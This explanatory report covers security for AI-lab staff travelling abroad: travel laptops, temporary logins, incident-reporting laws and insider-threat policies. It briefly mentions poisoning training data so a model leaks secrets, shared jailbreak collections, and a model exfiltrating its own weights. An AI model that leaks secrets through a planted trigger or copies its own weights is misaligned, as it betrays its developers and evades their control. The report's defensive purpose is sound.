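An offline laptop gives the speaker more freedom, but a researcher who spends three days writing down ideas for the next training run has put new secrets on a machine that was supposed to hold none. The laptop also has to stay offline. If its owner connects it to the hotel's Wi-Fi to check personal email, an attacker on that network can reach it, and any spyware already on the laptop can send out what it has recorded.

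Remote access lets travellers do more of their normal work. The University of Kansas' *Loaner Laptop/Azure Virtual Desktop Procedure*, in effect since February 2026, requires everyone who goes abroad on university business to take a borrowed laptop and work through a virtual desktop. The programs run on a remote server, which sends the laptop a picture of the screen and receives the user's typing and clicks. Travellers may not copy university data to the laptop or to a portable drive. Copying the laptop's drive therefore reveals little, but someone who has tampered with the laptop can still record the screen and keystrokes.

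Universities disagree about how much remote access is safe in China. The University of Texas at Austin forbids staff in China to use any of its systems, even to read forwarded email on a borrowed laptop, and temporarily disables accounts that connect. Northwestern University's *International Travel Standard for Technology and Endpoint Devices*, in force since June 2026, strongly recommends a clean laptop but lets travellers take their usual one and open non-sensitive data through a VPN. Kansas relies on its virtual desktop, subject to any restrictions its security office announces for the destination.

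At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would make access to algorithmic insights depend on a combination of conditions, including the person's role, the project, the location and the state of the laptop. At ISL4, they would allow remote access to insights only from approved fixed offices. Under the ISL4 rule, a researcher in a hotel room could use a clean laptop for routine email but not for research.

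Traveling with a normal work laptop is hard to justify for anyone who handles training secrets. It may still be reasonable for an employee, such as someone in marketing, whose account gives no access to anything a rival laboratory would want.

### Before departure

A technician should build the travel laptop from a standard installation, because restoring the traveller's own backup would bring back the old files and logins. The technician can also record the laptop's settings and take checksums of its startup software for comparison after the trip. Presentation files need cleaning as well, because they may contain hidden slides, comments and speaker notes. Exporting the talk as a PDF usually leaves these out.

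Some countries restrict encryption. UT Austin names China, Israel and Russia, and Kansas warns that disk encryption and its two-factor login software may break the law in some destinations. If a traveller cannot lawfully encrypt a drive, the drive should hold nothing the company would mind losing.

Preparing every traveller's laptop the same way also gives employees an innocent explanation for carrying an almost empty one. The NSF SECURE Center's guide describes a doctoral student whom US prosecutors charged with smuggling biological material and making false statements, and mentions that she had wiped her phone three days before landing.

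The traveller should use a temporary account instead of their normal one. The company can set it up to open only a new mailbox and a few chosen documents. A colleague should forward only the messages that matter, because automatic forwarding would send all new mail to the temporary account. During the trip, the company blocks the normal account from signing in abroad and suspends any special permissions, such as the right to read model weights. Then nobody can use those permissions by stealing the traveller's password or threatening the traveller, who can truthfully say that the account doesn't work.

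A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into the laptop, makes the temporary login harder to steal. When the traveller signs in, the server sends a random number, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the key. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature made for a fake sign-in page will not work on the real site. A texted code lacks this protection, because an attacker can use it on the real site after the traveller types it into a fake page. Central Washington University's checklist for travellers recommends tokens or authentication apps over text messages.

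The key protects only the sign-in, not the login token that the laptop stores afterwards. An officer who has the laptop, its passcode, the key and the key's PIN can also sign in.

The company can prevent that by keeping the temporary account switched off while the traveller crosses a border. It can also limit the account to certain hours. If the account works for two hours on each of three evenings during a five-day trip, it is open for

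$$\frac{3 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 5\%$$

of the time. The risk does not fall by 95 percent, because malware on the laptop can wait until the traveller signs in. The limit helps most against someone who copies a password or token and tries it later from another computer.

Restricting access by location is easier to get around than checking that the connection comes from the travel laptop itself. Servers usually infer a user's location from the internet address, and an attacker can route traffic through a computer in an allowed country.

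### During the trip

Before any checkpoint, the traveller should shut down the laptop and phone completely, so that disk encryption protects them fully. Central Washington University's high-risk checklist also advises turning devices off and on every day, because some malware does not survive a restart.

The checklist tells travellers to assume that hotel rooms and safes are not secure. A laptop locked in the hotel safe to satisfy American export rules may therefore still be within reach of hotel staff. The traveller has to carry it, even to dinner, which is a good reason to issue a small, light device.

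If an officer confiscates a borrowed laptop, Kansas lets the traveller give it up without penalty and advises asking for paperwork. If the officer returns it, the traveller should assume it is compromised and leave it off for the rest of the trip. Without the promise of no penalty, a junior researcher might try to protect the company by refusing to hand over the laptop, which is a crime in some countries. The company can make that promise because the laptop holds so little.

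### After the return

The company should close the temporary account as soon as the traveller has finished with it, even if the laptop has not been returned. Kansas gives staff five business days to return a borrowed device. If an AI developer waited that long to close the account, a login copied on a Wednesday could still work on the Friday of the following week. The company must also end the account's open sessions, because some tokens remain valid after a password change. The traveller should change every other password they used on the trip, from a computer that did not travel. UT Austin suggests keeping a list of them along the way.

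Technicians then inspect the laptop before it connects to the company's network. If they find signs of tampering, or if the laptop was out of the traveller's sight, specialists should examine it before anyone wipes it, since wiping destroys evidence. Otherwise, the technicians can erase the drive and reinstall the software. Kansas erases every borrowed laptop and has users transfer any files they need through a web storage service rather than directly to the university's drives. Documents can carry malware, so plain-text notes are safer to keep than files that can run code.

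Erasing the drive may leave altered firmware behind. The company may prefer to retire the laptop if the traveller has very valuable access or an officer took the machine into another room. It would lose one laptop but avoid the risk that reusing a compromised machine could give an attacker a way into the network.

UT Austin advises all travellers to assume their devices are compromised, because attackers may stay quiet for months. It cites the US Chamber of Commerce, which learned from the FBI that servers in China had been taking information from four of its Asia policy experts, all of whom often travelled to China. Their travel makes a compromised device a plausible source, but the university's account does not establish how the theft began.

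### A five-day conference in London

Two hypothetical employees of a San Francisco developer plan to attend the same conference in London. One is an engineer whose account can read the weights of the company's newest model. The other is a researcher who cannot access the weights but designs the filters for the model's training data. They fly out on Monday and return on Friday.

| Stage | Engineer with weight access | Researcher without weight access |
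|---|---|---|
| Request, three weeks ahead | The company approves the trip without remote access and names a deputy | The company approves the trip with limited remote access |
| Friday before departure | Gets an offline laptop with the talk as a PDF; the company suspends permission to read the weights | Gets a clean laptop, a temporary account and a security key |
| Monday, at the border | Carries the laptop and phone switched off | Does the same; the temporary account is not yet active |
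| Tuesday, at the conference | Presents, then takes the laptop to dinner | Signs in from 7 to 9 p.m. to read email |
| Wednesday, a training run fails | Leaves the repair to the deputy | Answers a general question by email but does not ask for the filter code |
| Friday, inspection in San Francisco | Unlocks the laptop, and the officer looks through the slides | Unlocks the laptop, and the officer takes it to another room for 40 minutes |
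| After the return | Hands in the laptop for wiping and gets the permission back | Leaves the laptop off and hands it in; the company, which closed the account on Thursday night, retires the machine |

A company that relied on a list of dangerous countries would probably have let both of them take their normal laptops. Northwestern allows normal laptops on trips to Britain, and according to Harvard University's *International travel loaner devices*, Harvard lends devices only for a short list of high-risk destinations that does not include Britain. Harvard also asks for at least ten business days' notice, and the three weeks in the example leave time for that and for finding a deputy.

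The traveling engineer needs a deputy because training will predictably be interrupted during the trip. At the rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, there would be about 43 interruptions in five days. Software handles most such failures, but if the engineer is the only person who can repair the rest, someone will soon propose restoring the engineer's access for the night. The company would then be hastily exposing its most valuable asset to a hotel network.

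The researcher gets more remote access than the engineer because the researcher's temporary account opens less valuable material. But the researcher may know more that a rival could use immediately, so both need the same briefing about conversations, whichever laptops they carry.

### Where the practice breaks down

A clean laptop doesn't protect what its owner remembers, so the University of Toronto's *Traveler's safety handbook* (2026) gives advice on travel devices and also suggests polite ways to change the subject.

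A personal phone can undo much of the preparation. A researcher who leaves the work laptop at home but still has the company's chat on a personal phone has gained very little. Northwestern notes that smartphones also hold email, cloud storage and VPN software. For its two higher-risk groups of countries, it recommends a simple phone for calls and texts, but it neither supplies one nor pays for it. Few travellers will buy a second phone themselves and give up maps, boarding passes and banking. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would bar personal devices from AI research. That would keep work chats and documents off the phone, but it may still hold old whiteboard photographs that its owner has forgotten. Security keys also help, because employees who sign in with them don't need a personal phone for login codes.

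Inconvenient rules also lead people to work around them. An audit of the US Secret Service found that staff had used personal phones on protective operations because their official ones lacked security software needed overseas, MeriTalk reported in June 2026. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an expert named Wackrow, who said of the audit that people who think the approved way will fail "build an unofficial path". The agency's technicians had not followed their own procedures either. According to FedScoop, one employee said that their phone had not been wiped in eight years and 20 international trips.

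Other American agencies have had similar trouble. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) requires staff to get authorisation and a risk assessment before taking a phone abroad, and an inspection afterwards. Biometric Update's *CBP fails to protect data on tens of thousands of mobile devices* reports that employees took agency phones on 10,957 foreign trips in two years without consistently completing those steps. The emergency-management agency FEMA is supposed to disable any phone that appears abroad without permission, but HSToday reports that it did so for only two of the nine phones in an auditor's sample. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Strengthen Its Process to Monitor and Mitigate International Travel* (2026) found that staff took official devices on thousands of trips and that the Board had no formal programme to prepare them.

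AI companies may do better, since they have fewer staff and more money per employee. But researchers who are used to working from anywhere will probably be less patient with restrictions than federal agents. A clean laptop that lets them read email and edit slides may protect more than an offline one left in the hotel while they work on a personal tablet. A company can check whether its travel laptops are practical by asking returning travellers what they couldn't do and counting how many laptops come back on time.

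### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published study appears to have tested whether travel devices reduce theft. UT Austin calls borrowing a laptop perhaps the "most significant and effective step" a traveller can take, but gives no figures. The audits counted missed procedures, not stolen secrets, so they do not show whether leaving the phone unwiped for eight years led to any harm.

The NSF SECURE Center offers travellers three case studies. Two concern researchers accused of smuggling biological samples into the United States, and one concerns monitoring software that Chinese authorities ordered hotels to install for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. None involves a secret stolen from a laptop. The centre says it hopes to build a collection of reported incidents.

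The case for travel devices therefore rests on reasoning, which is stronger for some measures than for others. Leaving files at home works however skilled the attacker is, because nobody can copy a file from a laptop that does not contain it. The value of wiping or retiring laptops and limiting login hours depends on how often attackers tamper with researchers' devices and what they do next, and there are no public figures for either. This uncertainty may be why three universities have different rules for travel to China.

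A company could collect some evidence of its own by putting a decoy login on each travel laptop that opens nothing and that the traveller never uses. If anyone tried it, the company would know that someone had copied the login. An unused decoy would be weaker evidence that nothing was stolen, because a careful thief might take the slides and leave the login alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a similar trick for documents at ISL4, in which the company gives different people slightly different versions of a secret so that it can trace a leak.

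## What should be reported, to whom and how soon?

A company can cancel a stolen login within minutes of hearing about it. Often only the traveller knows that something has gone wrong, so the company depends on them to call.

### What to report

No published standard sets reporting deadlines for AI companies' travellers. A sensible deadline depends on how quickly an attacker could use what the traveller has lost.

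| Event | Possible harm | When to report | Company's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen device | Someone has its data and stored logins | At once | Cancel the logins |
| Inspection in the owner's presence | An officer read or photographed files | The same day | List the files the officer could see |
| Device out of sight | Someone copied or altered it | As soon as the traveller can call | Close the account; tell the traveller to leave the device off |
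| Forced unlock | Everything the device can open | As soon as the traveller can call | Close the account; replace any passcode used elsewhere |
| Suspicious contact | One of several approaches to staff | Within a day, or at once if there is a threat | Compare it with other reports |
| Unexpected login prompt | Someone else has the password | At once | Reset the password and check recent sign-ins |

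An unexpected login prompt is the warning sign travellers are most likely to ignore. Many companies ask employees to approve each sign-in on their phone. A request that the employee did not start often means that someone else has just entered the right password. Refusing it blocks that attempt, but the attacker still has the password and can try again at 3 a.m., when a tired traveller might press "approve".

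Travellers need one phone number that security staff answer day and night, printed on a card in case they lose their phone. They should not call from the suspect device. An airport or hotel phone may not be private either, but in the first call travellers need to give only their name, the device and the time it left their control.

### Forty minutes in another room

In the London conference example, a border officer in San Francisco took the researcher's unlocked laptop away for 40 minutes. The company had closed the researcher's temporary account the night before, so a copied login would have been useless. If the account had still been open, it would have been more important to report the incident within the next few hours.

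| Time | Researcher | Security team | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 2:10 p.m. | Notes the time, any badge number and which programs are open | | |
| 2:50 p.m. | Gets the laptop back and switches it off | | |
| 3:05 p.m. | Calls from an airport phone | Records the device and the times | |
| 3:10 p.m. | Says whether the officer also had the passcode and security key | Closes the account and ends its open sessions | |
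| 3:30 p.m. | Goes home | Checks everything the account has done since 2:10 | Tell staff to keep the logs |
| Friday evening | Writes down what happened, for the lawyers | Lists what the account could open | Check the laptop's contents for personal, legally privileged or export-controlled data |
| Monday | Hands in the laptop | Has a specialist examine it before the company retires it | Decide whether to notify anyone outside the company |
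| Three weeks later | | | Ask CBP whether it has kept a copy |

The account stays open for an hour after the laptop leaves the researcher's sight. If the researcher waited until 9 a.m. on Monday to report it, the account would stay open for almost 67 hours. Logins that expire after 12 hours would limit the damage from a copied token, but not from a copied password. Even one hour is long enough to download many documents, so the security team has to check the logs as well as close the account.

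The officer was probably looking for something unrelated to AI. The company should act anyway, because the trip is over and closing a temporary account takes almost no effort.

### The rules for people with security clearances

For decades, the US government has required people with access to secrets to file reports. Its common rules, Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), took effect in June 2017 and cover people who have access to classified information or hold sensitive posts. They must submit an itinerary and get approval before a private trip abroad, according to *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They also receive a security briefing and must report any change to the itinerary within five business days of returning.

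DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid* adds passport details, foreign travelling companions, planned foreign contacts and an emergency contact to what contractors' staff must report before departure. On their return, travellers report unplanned contacts, suspicious events and any legal or customs incidents, which would include a laptop inspection at a foreign border.

The Energy Department's rules are stricter. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE and SNL Reporting Requirements of Security Interest* (2026) requires people with clearances at this nuclear weapons laboratory to report private trips to any country at least 30 calendar days ahead. They must report most other events immediately if possible, and within two working days at the latest. Someone whose laptop disappeared on a Friday afternoon could wait until Tuesday and still meet the final deadline. That may be soon enough for reconsidering a person's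 clearance, but a stolen login needs to be cancelled much sooner.

ODNI says early notice of travel lets an employer warn staff about threats at their destination and help if something happens. After several espionage cases, colleagues said they had noticed odd behaviour but had not known whom to tell. A company can fix that cheaply by giving everyone the same phone number for reporting concerns.

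### What a company without clearances can copy

Sandia National Laboratories has a shorter list of what must be reported by staff who have no clearance and are not seeking one. They must report travel to countries on a "sensitive" list and travel anywhere to discuss sensitive subjects, but not an ordinary holiday in France. They must also report theft of property and contact with foreign nationals whose requests could be elicitation.

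This shorter list is a better model for an AI company. The company could ask for notice of every work trip, and of private trips on which someone will carry a work device or discuss unpublished research. Thirty days' notice is reasonable for a conference but not for an emergency such as a parent's funeral. Sandia lets emergency travelers file their report when they return, if they tell a manager.

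Other parts of the clearance system would cause legal trouble in a private company. Under SEAD 3, people are expected to report colleagues' heavy drinking, unexplained wealth and apparent mental health problems. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits employers' medical questions to those that are job-related and consistent with business necessity, so a general duty to report colleagues' mental health would be hard to defend. A company that asked only its Chinese-born staff about family visits would risk a discrimination claim. It is safer to base a travel rule on the destination, the device and the employee's access.

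US labour law also protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and working conditions with one another, so banning discussion of the company's travel rules could be unlawful. In the European Union and Britain, an employer needs a lawful basis for collecting travel details and must not keep them longer than necessary. Employees' consent is a weak basis because they can rarely refuse freely. A company could delete most itineraries once it has dealt with the returned devices, although export rules may require it to keep some screening records for longer. Deletion also improves security, because a list of where every senior researcher will be next month would help a spy.

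### When state law requires a report

Developers do not have to share most of these internal reports outside the company. American AI safety laws mainly require them to report physical harm and serious loss of control, not the loss of secrets.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers its model has been stolen therefore does not have to report it under this clause until somebody is hurt. By then, it may be impossible to tell that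 the stolen copy was involved.

A second deadline, of 24 hours, does not clearly fill this gap. It requires developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the law does not treat a theft as such an incident if it has not yet injured anyone, however dangerous the model is. The law also covers catastrophic harm, including property losses above $1 billion, but only if the model itself does something such as carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, so a person's theft of weights worth $2 billion would not qualify.

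New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury condition but a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that smaller frontier developers must report incidents too.

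Illinois will also start enforcing a 72-hour reporting limit in 2027. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, makes weight theft reportable only in cases of death or injury, as the other two states do.

Congress could still change these duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that no federal statute yet overrode state AI laws. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, though one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

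### The European code

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering theft itself. Signing is voluntary, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers who do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

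Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories must send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code defines exfiltration as an unauthorised person, or the model itself, accessing or moving weights or "associated assets" from secure storage. It does not define those assets, so a signatory could argue about whether they include training code.

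Two details make the duty less certain. The deadline applies if the model's "involvement" led to the breach, which is an odd way to describe theft of the model itself. The code also gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to health or property. A company could argue that a quiet theft has not yet caused any of these. But the code expressly includes exfiltration by outsiders, so a signatory that discovers a weight theft would be unwise not to report it.

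| Rule | Closest trigger | Deadline | Stolen laptop | Leaked training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Weight theft that results in death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Only if it leads to such a theft | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Only if it leads to such a theft | No |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft | 5 days for the first report | Only if it leads to a serious breach | Probably not |
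| US export disclosure (voluntary) | Possible breach of export rules | First notice as soon as possible; full account normally within 180 days | Only if the trip or the loss broke the rules | Rarely |

A stolen laptop is more likely to trigger a data protection deadline than an AI safety one. If it held unencrypted personal data covered by EU law, the employer normally has 72 hours to notify a regulator, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company can also report a theft to the FBI whether or not any of these duties apply.

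### Disclosing an export breach

A company can seek a lower penalty for an export violation by disclosing it to BIS. It sends a short first notice, then normally has 180 days to investigate and send a full account. Under guidelines that BIS revised in 2024, deliberately hiding a significant possible violation can increase the penalty.

The scheme covers cases such as a forgotten folder of listed chip designs on a laptop in Shanghai. The theft of a laptop does not by itself make a lawful trip unlawful, but it may reveal that the traveller failed to keep the laptop under effective control, for example by leaving it on a hotel desk. A leaked training method seldom raises an export problem unless it reached someone in an embargoed country or at a blacklisted company.

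The company can lose the benefit of disclosing if the government has already learned the same facts from another source and begun to investigate. That could happen quickly after a border search, because an officer who copied the laptop may find the folder before the company's lawyers know it exists, so the lawyers in the 40-minute example check the laptop's contents on the first evening.

### Warning other companies

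A spy who fails to recruit a researcher at one company may approach a researcher at a competitor the next day. The main channel for warnings between American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats of unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how the agreement worked were unclear.

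The following February, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. It also announced plans to try sharing with developers outside the Forum. None of its examples involves someone approaching an employee. A recruiter who offers money for weights would fit the agreement's category of threats to models, but a friendly engineer who asks how a company filters its data fits less clearly, because the engineer is not seeking access to a model.

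In May 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argued for keeping voluntary sharing separate from legally required reports. It contends that near misses are better suited to voluntary channels and that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or lawsuits. The Forum's members are the companies these laws regulate, so they have an interest in narrow reporting duties. The argument is still plausible for approaches to staff, since a company would hesitate to describe a failed recruitment attempt if that triggered a 72-hour deadline.

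The brief also warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. Current laws mostly avoid this problem. California and New York ask for a short, plain statement that the developer can amend, and the EU code leaves root-cause analysis for later reports.

A useful warning would give the stranger's name, cover story and questions but leave out the name of the researcher they approached. It would also separate what happened from what the company suspects. Otherwise, six companies might treat an academic as a spy for asking a lot of questions.

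### Why people keep quiet

Punishing people for honest reports can make silence the sensible choice. A self-interested employee who has made a mistake will report it only if

$$r < p \times c,$$

where $r$ is the cost to the employee of reporting, $p$ is the chance that the company finds out anyway, and $c$ is the cost if it does. Suppose a report brings a written warning, and the employee thinks dismissal would be 20 times worse. If the chance of discovery is 2 percent, silence has an expected cost of 0.4 warnings and reporting costs a full one. The company could threaten something worse than dismissal, but it is easier to drop the warning.

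Most of the evidence for no-blame reporting comes from aviation and medicine. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in aviation in 2001, and reports to its air traffic control company rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. In the United States, pilots report mistakes to NASA rather than to the regulator, and can normally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they file within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, treats whether reports go to a regulator or another agency as one of the main design decisions for AI.

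In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units with more open leadership recorded more medication errors. She concluded that staff in those units were more willing to report errors, not that they made more of them. An AI company that receives no reports from travelling staff should therefore not assume that there were no incidents.

This evidence shows that people report more when they have less to fear, but not that no-blame rules prevent theft. Pilots and nurses seldom have a reason to make errors on purpose, whereas an insider might confess to a small lapse to hide a larger one, much as Linwei Ding told Google only about his latest uploads. A company can promise not to punish people who report honestly and promptly, and still check the logs after each report.

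A company could also test whether staff believe the promise by asking returning travellers, in an anonymous survey, whether anything happened that they did not report. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* similarly counts anonymous surveys as evidence of whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks.

### When a report puts the traveller at risk

An employer's promise not to punish an employee does not bind prosecutors. In the United States, the company generally decides whether to disclose confidential talks between an employee and its lawyers, and it can give them to the government in return for lenient treatment. A researcher who writes "the lawyers told me not to take that folder, but I forgot" may save the company money but also supply evidence for a criminal case. The Fifth Amendment normally does not protect employees from questions by a private employer.

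The company can reduce this conflict by splitting the report in two. The security team needs to know immediately which device is affected and since when, and those facts seldom incriminate anyone. The traveller's explanation of how it happened can wait until the company's lawyers have made clear whom they represent. If the traveller may have broken the law, the company can pay for a separate lawyer. Travellers should not leave out or change facts to protect themselves, because a false account can be worse than the original mistake.

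Reporting from abroad can be an offence. A British notice to disclose an encryption key may order the recipient to keep the notice secret, and breaking that order carries up to five years in prison, though the recipient may still consult a lawyer. China's counter-espionage law requires people to keep the secrets of counter-espionage work, which could make it risky to describe an inspection by state security officers. The card in the traveller's wallet should therefore also list a local lawyer's number, and the temporary account should close automatically at a set time to protect the company even if the traveller cannot lawfully explain what happened.

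## What do AI developers do about insiders, and does it cover travel?

Leading AI developers have published policies in which they promise to protect model weights from theft, and some of these policies name insiders as a threat. None of the six policies compared here appears to contain a rule about staff travel. The companies' internal rules may go further, since OpenAI trains its staff to expect approaches from spies, but outsiders cannot check this because those rules are private.

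### What six companies have published

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven of the policies include security for model weights. Most tie the level of protection to what a model can do. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer has to guard the weights more closely.

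The table covers the 2025 versions that METR compared, some of which the companies have since replaced.

| Developer and policy | What it promises about insiders |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Protection against ordinary employees, but not "sophisticated" or state-compromised insiders |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Security controls, including limits on access, for models above a "High" danger threshold |
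| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | RAND's SL2 for most dangerous abilities, and SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Access to a high-risk model only for a core research team, and to a critical-risk one only for a few experts |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Protection of high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats |
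| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Protection against theft by a motivated non-state actor |

Microsoft makes the most direct promise about insiders. DeepMind covers them only through RAND's security-level scale, on which SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. A DeepMind model that could help with weapons but not with AI research would get only SL2, which is meant to stop opportunistic outsiders. Meta's rule reduces the number of people who could steal a model but doesn't address how to catch one who does. xAI's promise concerns non-state actors, which could include an employee acting alone but probably not one recruited by a foreign government.

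These promises mainly cover weights, but travelling researchers are more likely to carry logins and unpublished methods. A company could keep every promise in the table and still let a researcher fly to a conference with training code on their laptop.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties" and, according to the text quoted by METR, to comply with the framework they publish. This gives their commitments some legal force, but may encourage companies to word them vaguely, because precise commitments are easier to break.

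The European code for general-purpose AI is more specific about insiders. Signatories must include insider threats in their security goals. The code also calls for background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights, and for training staff to recognise and report insider threats. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Neither the code nor the Californian law sets a travel rule.

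### Anthropic's exception for some insiders

Anthropic's early policies used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. The exact wording of each level therefore mattered, because a standard Anthropic couldn't meet might have forced a pause.

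Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, roughly those who had or could request access to systems that process weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused the company of quietly weakening its security standard just before it had to meet it. If many technical employees could get such access, he argued, the exception covered a large share of the people best placed to steal a model. He also doubted that a company could stop organised criminals from stealing a model if it couldn't stop its own staff, because hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. That objection applies to travel too, since someone who steals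 an employee's login in a hotel gets the same access as the employee.

Anthropic called the change minor, arguing that theft of the weights contributed little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address, such as amateurs getting help with weapons. This is plausible for amateurs, who would find it easier to misuse the public model than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. The argument is less reassuring about insiders who could sell the weights or give them to a group that would publish them.

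A second dispute arose in November 2025 over whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that ASL-3 still required protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by large technology companies, including Amazon and Google. Habryka argued that a determined team inside one of those companies could probably get the weights from that company's machines, so Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment.

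Jason Clinton, one of Anthropic's security chiefs, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections without exception everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka had described a plausible attack but had not shown that any safeguard was missing, and Clinton gave no technical evidence for his assurance. Outsiders would need an independent audit of the cloud arrangements to settle the question.

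The exception probably no longer stands. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy in February. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads it as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards and now requiring protection against insiders. He adds that Anthropic recommends the whole industry defend against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, at RAND's SL4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has a section of industry recommendations and moves its notes on ASLs to an appendix.

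A recommendation to the industry is weaker than a commitment by one company. But including the chief executive addresses a weakness, because junior staff may find it hard to refuse an improper request from the head of the company. Chief executives also travel widely and meet foreign officials, who may pressure them.

### RAND's ladder for protecting insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what protection against insiders would involve, in much more detail than any company's policy does. Their July 2026 study grew out of a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person and ten contributed separately, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts.

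The paper lists 44 routes by which someone could obtain an algorithmic insight, 38 of which come from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Five of the six new routes involve people talking, watching or listening: former employees, elicitation, looking over someone's shoulder, and surveillance from outside or inside a building. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

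The experts voted yes or no on whether each class of attacker could use each route, and on whether a company could counter it. The researchers combined the votes into scores from 1 to 5 and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find levels where protection was too weak or stronger than needed. The experts rated human intelligence, their main concern, as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

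The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL4 would also apply everything below it.

| Level | Staff | Devices and remote work | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Confidentiality agreements that mention insights | Threat-detection software on important devices | No specific rule |
| ISL2 | Security training, sharing only with teams that need to know, formal exit procedures | Encryption and central management of work laptops and phones | No specific rule |
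| ISL3 | Screening of new staff, monitoring of behaviour, spot checks | No personal devices for AI research and no external drives | No specific rule |
| ISL4 | Reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving secure rooms | Remote access only from a few approved, fixed offices | Restrictions and advance approval, especially for high-risk destinations |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearance, with no access to several of the most secret areas at once | No remote work on insights | Security review and senior approval for high-risk trips, with some trips or roles barred |

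The main text describes the ISL5 rule as a travel ban, but the detailed appendix allows some trips with approval. ISL5 could also require staff to live on or next to the site.

Travel rules first appear at ISL4, the level meant to stop intelligence agencies. That seems late. Physical security is weaker at conferences and on trips, according to the study, and a criminal group or a rival's hired spy can also steal a laptop from a hotel. A company aiming for ISL3 would be wise to issue travel devices even though the benchmark does not specifically require them.

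From SL2 up, RAND's security levels require weights to be kept only on servers. There is no equivalent rule for insights, because researchers need to read, discuss and remember them. To protect insights to a comparable degree, a company has to restrict where its researchers go and whom they talk to.

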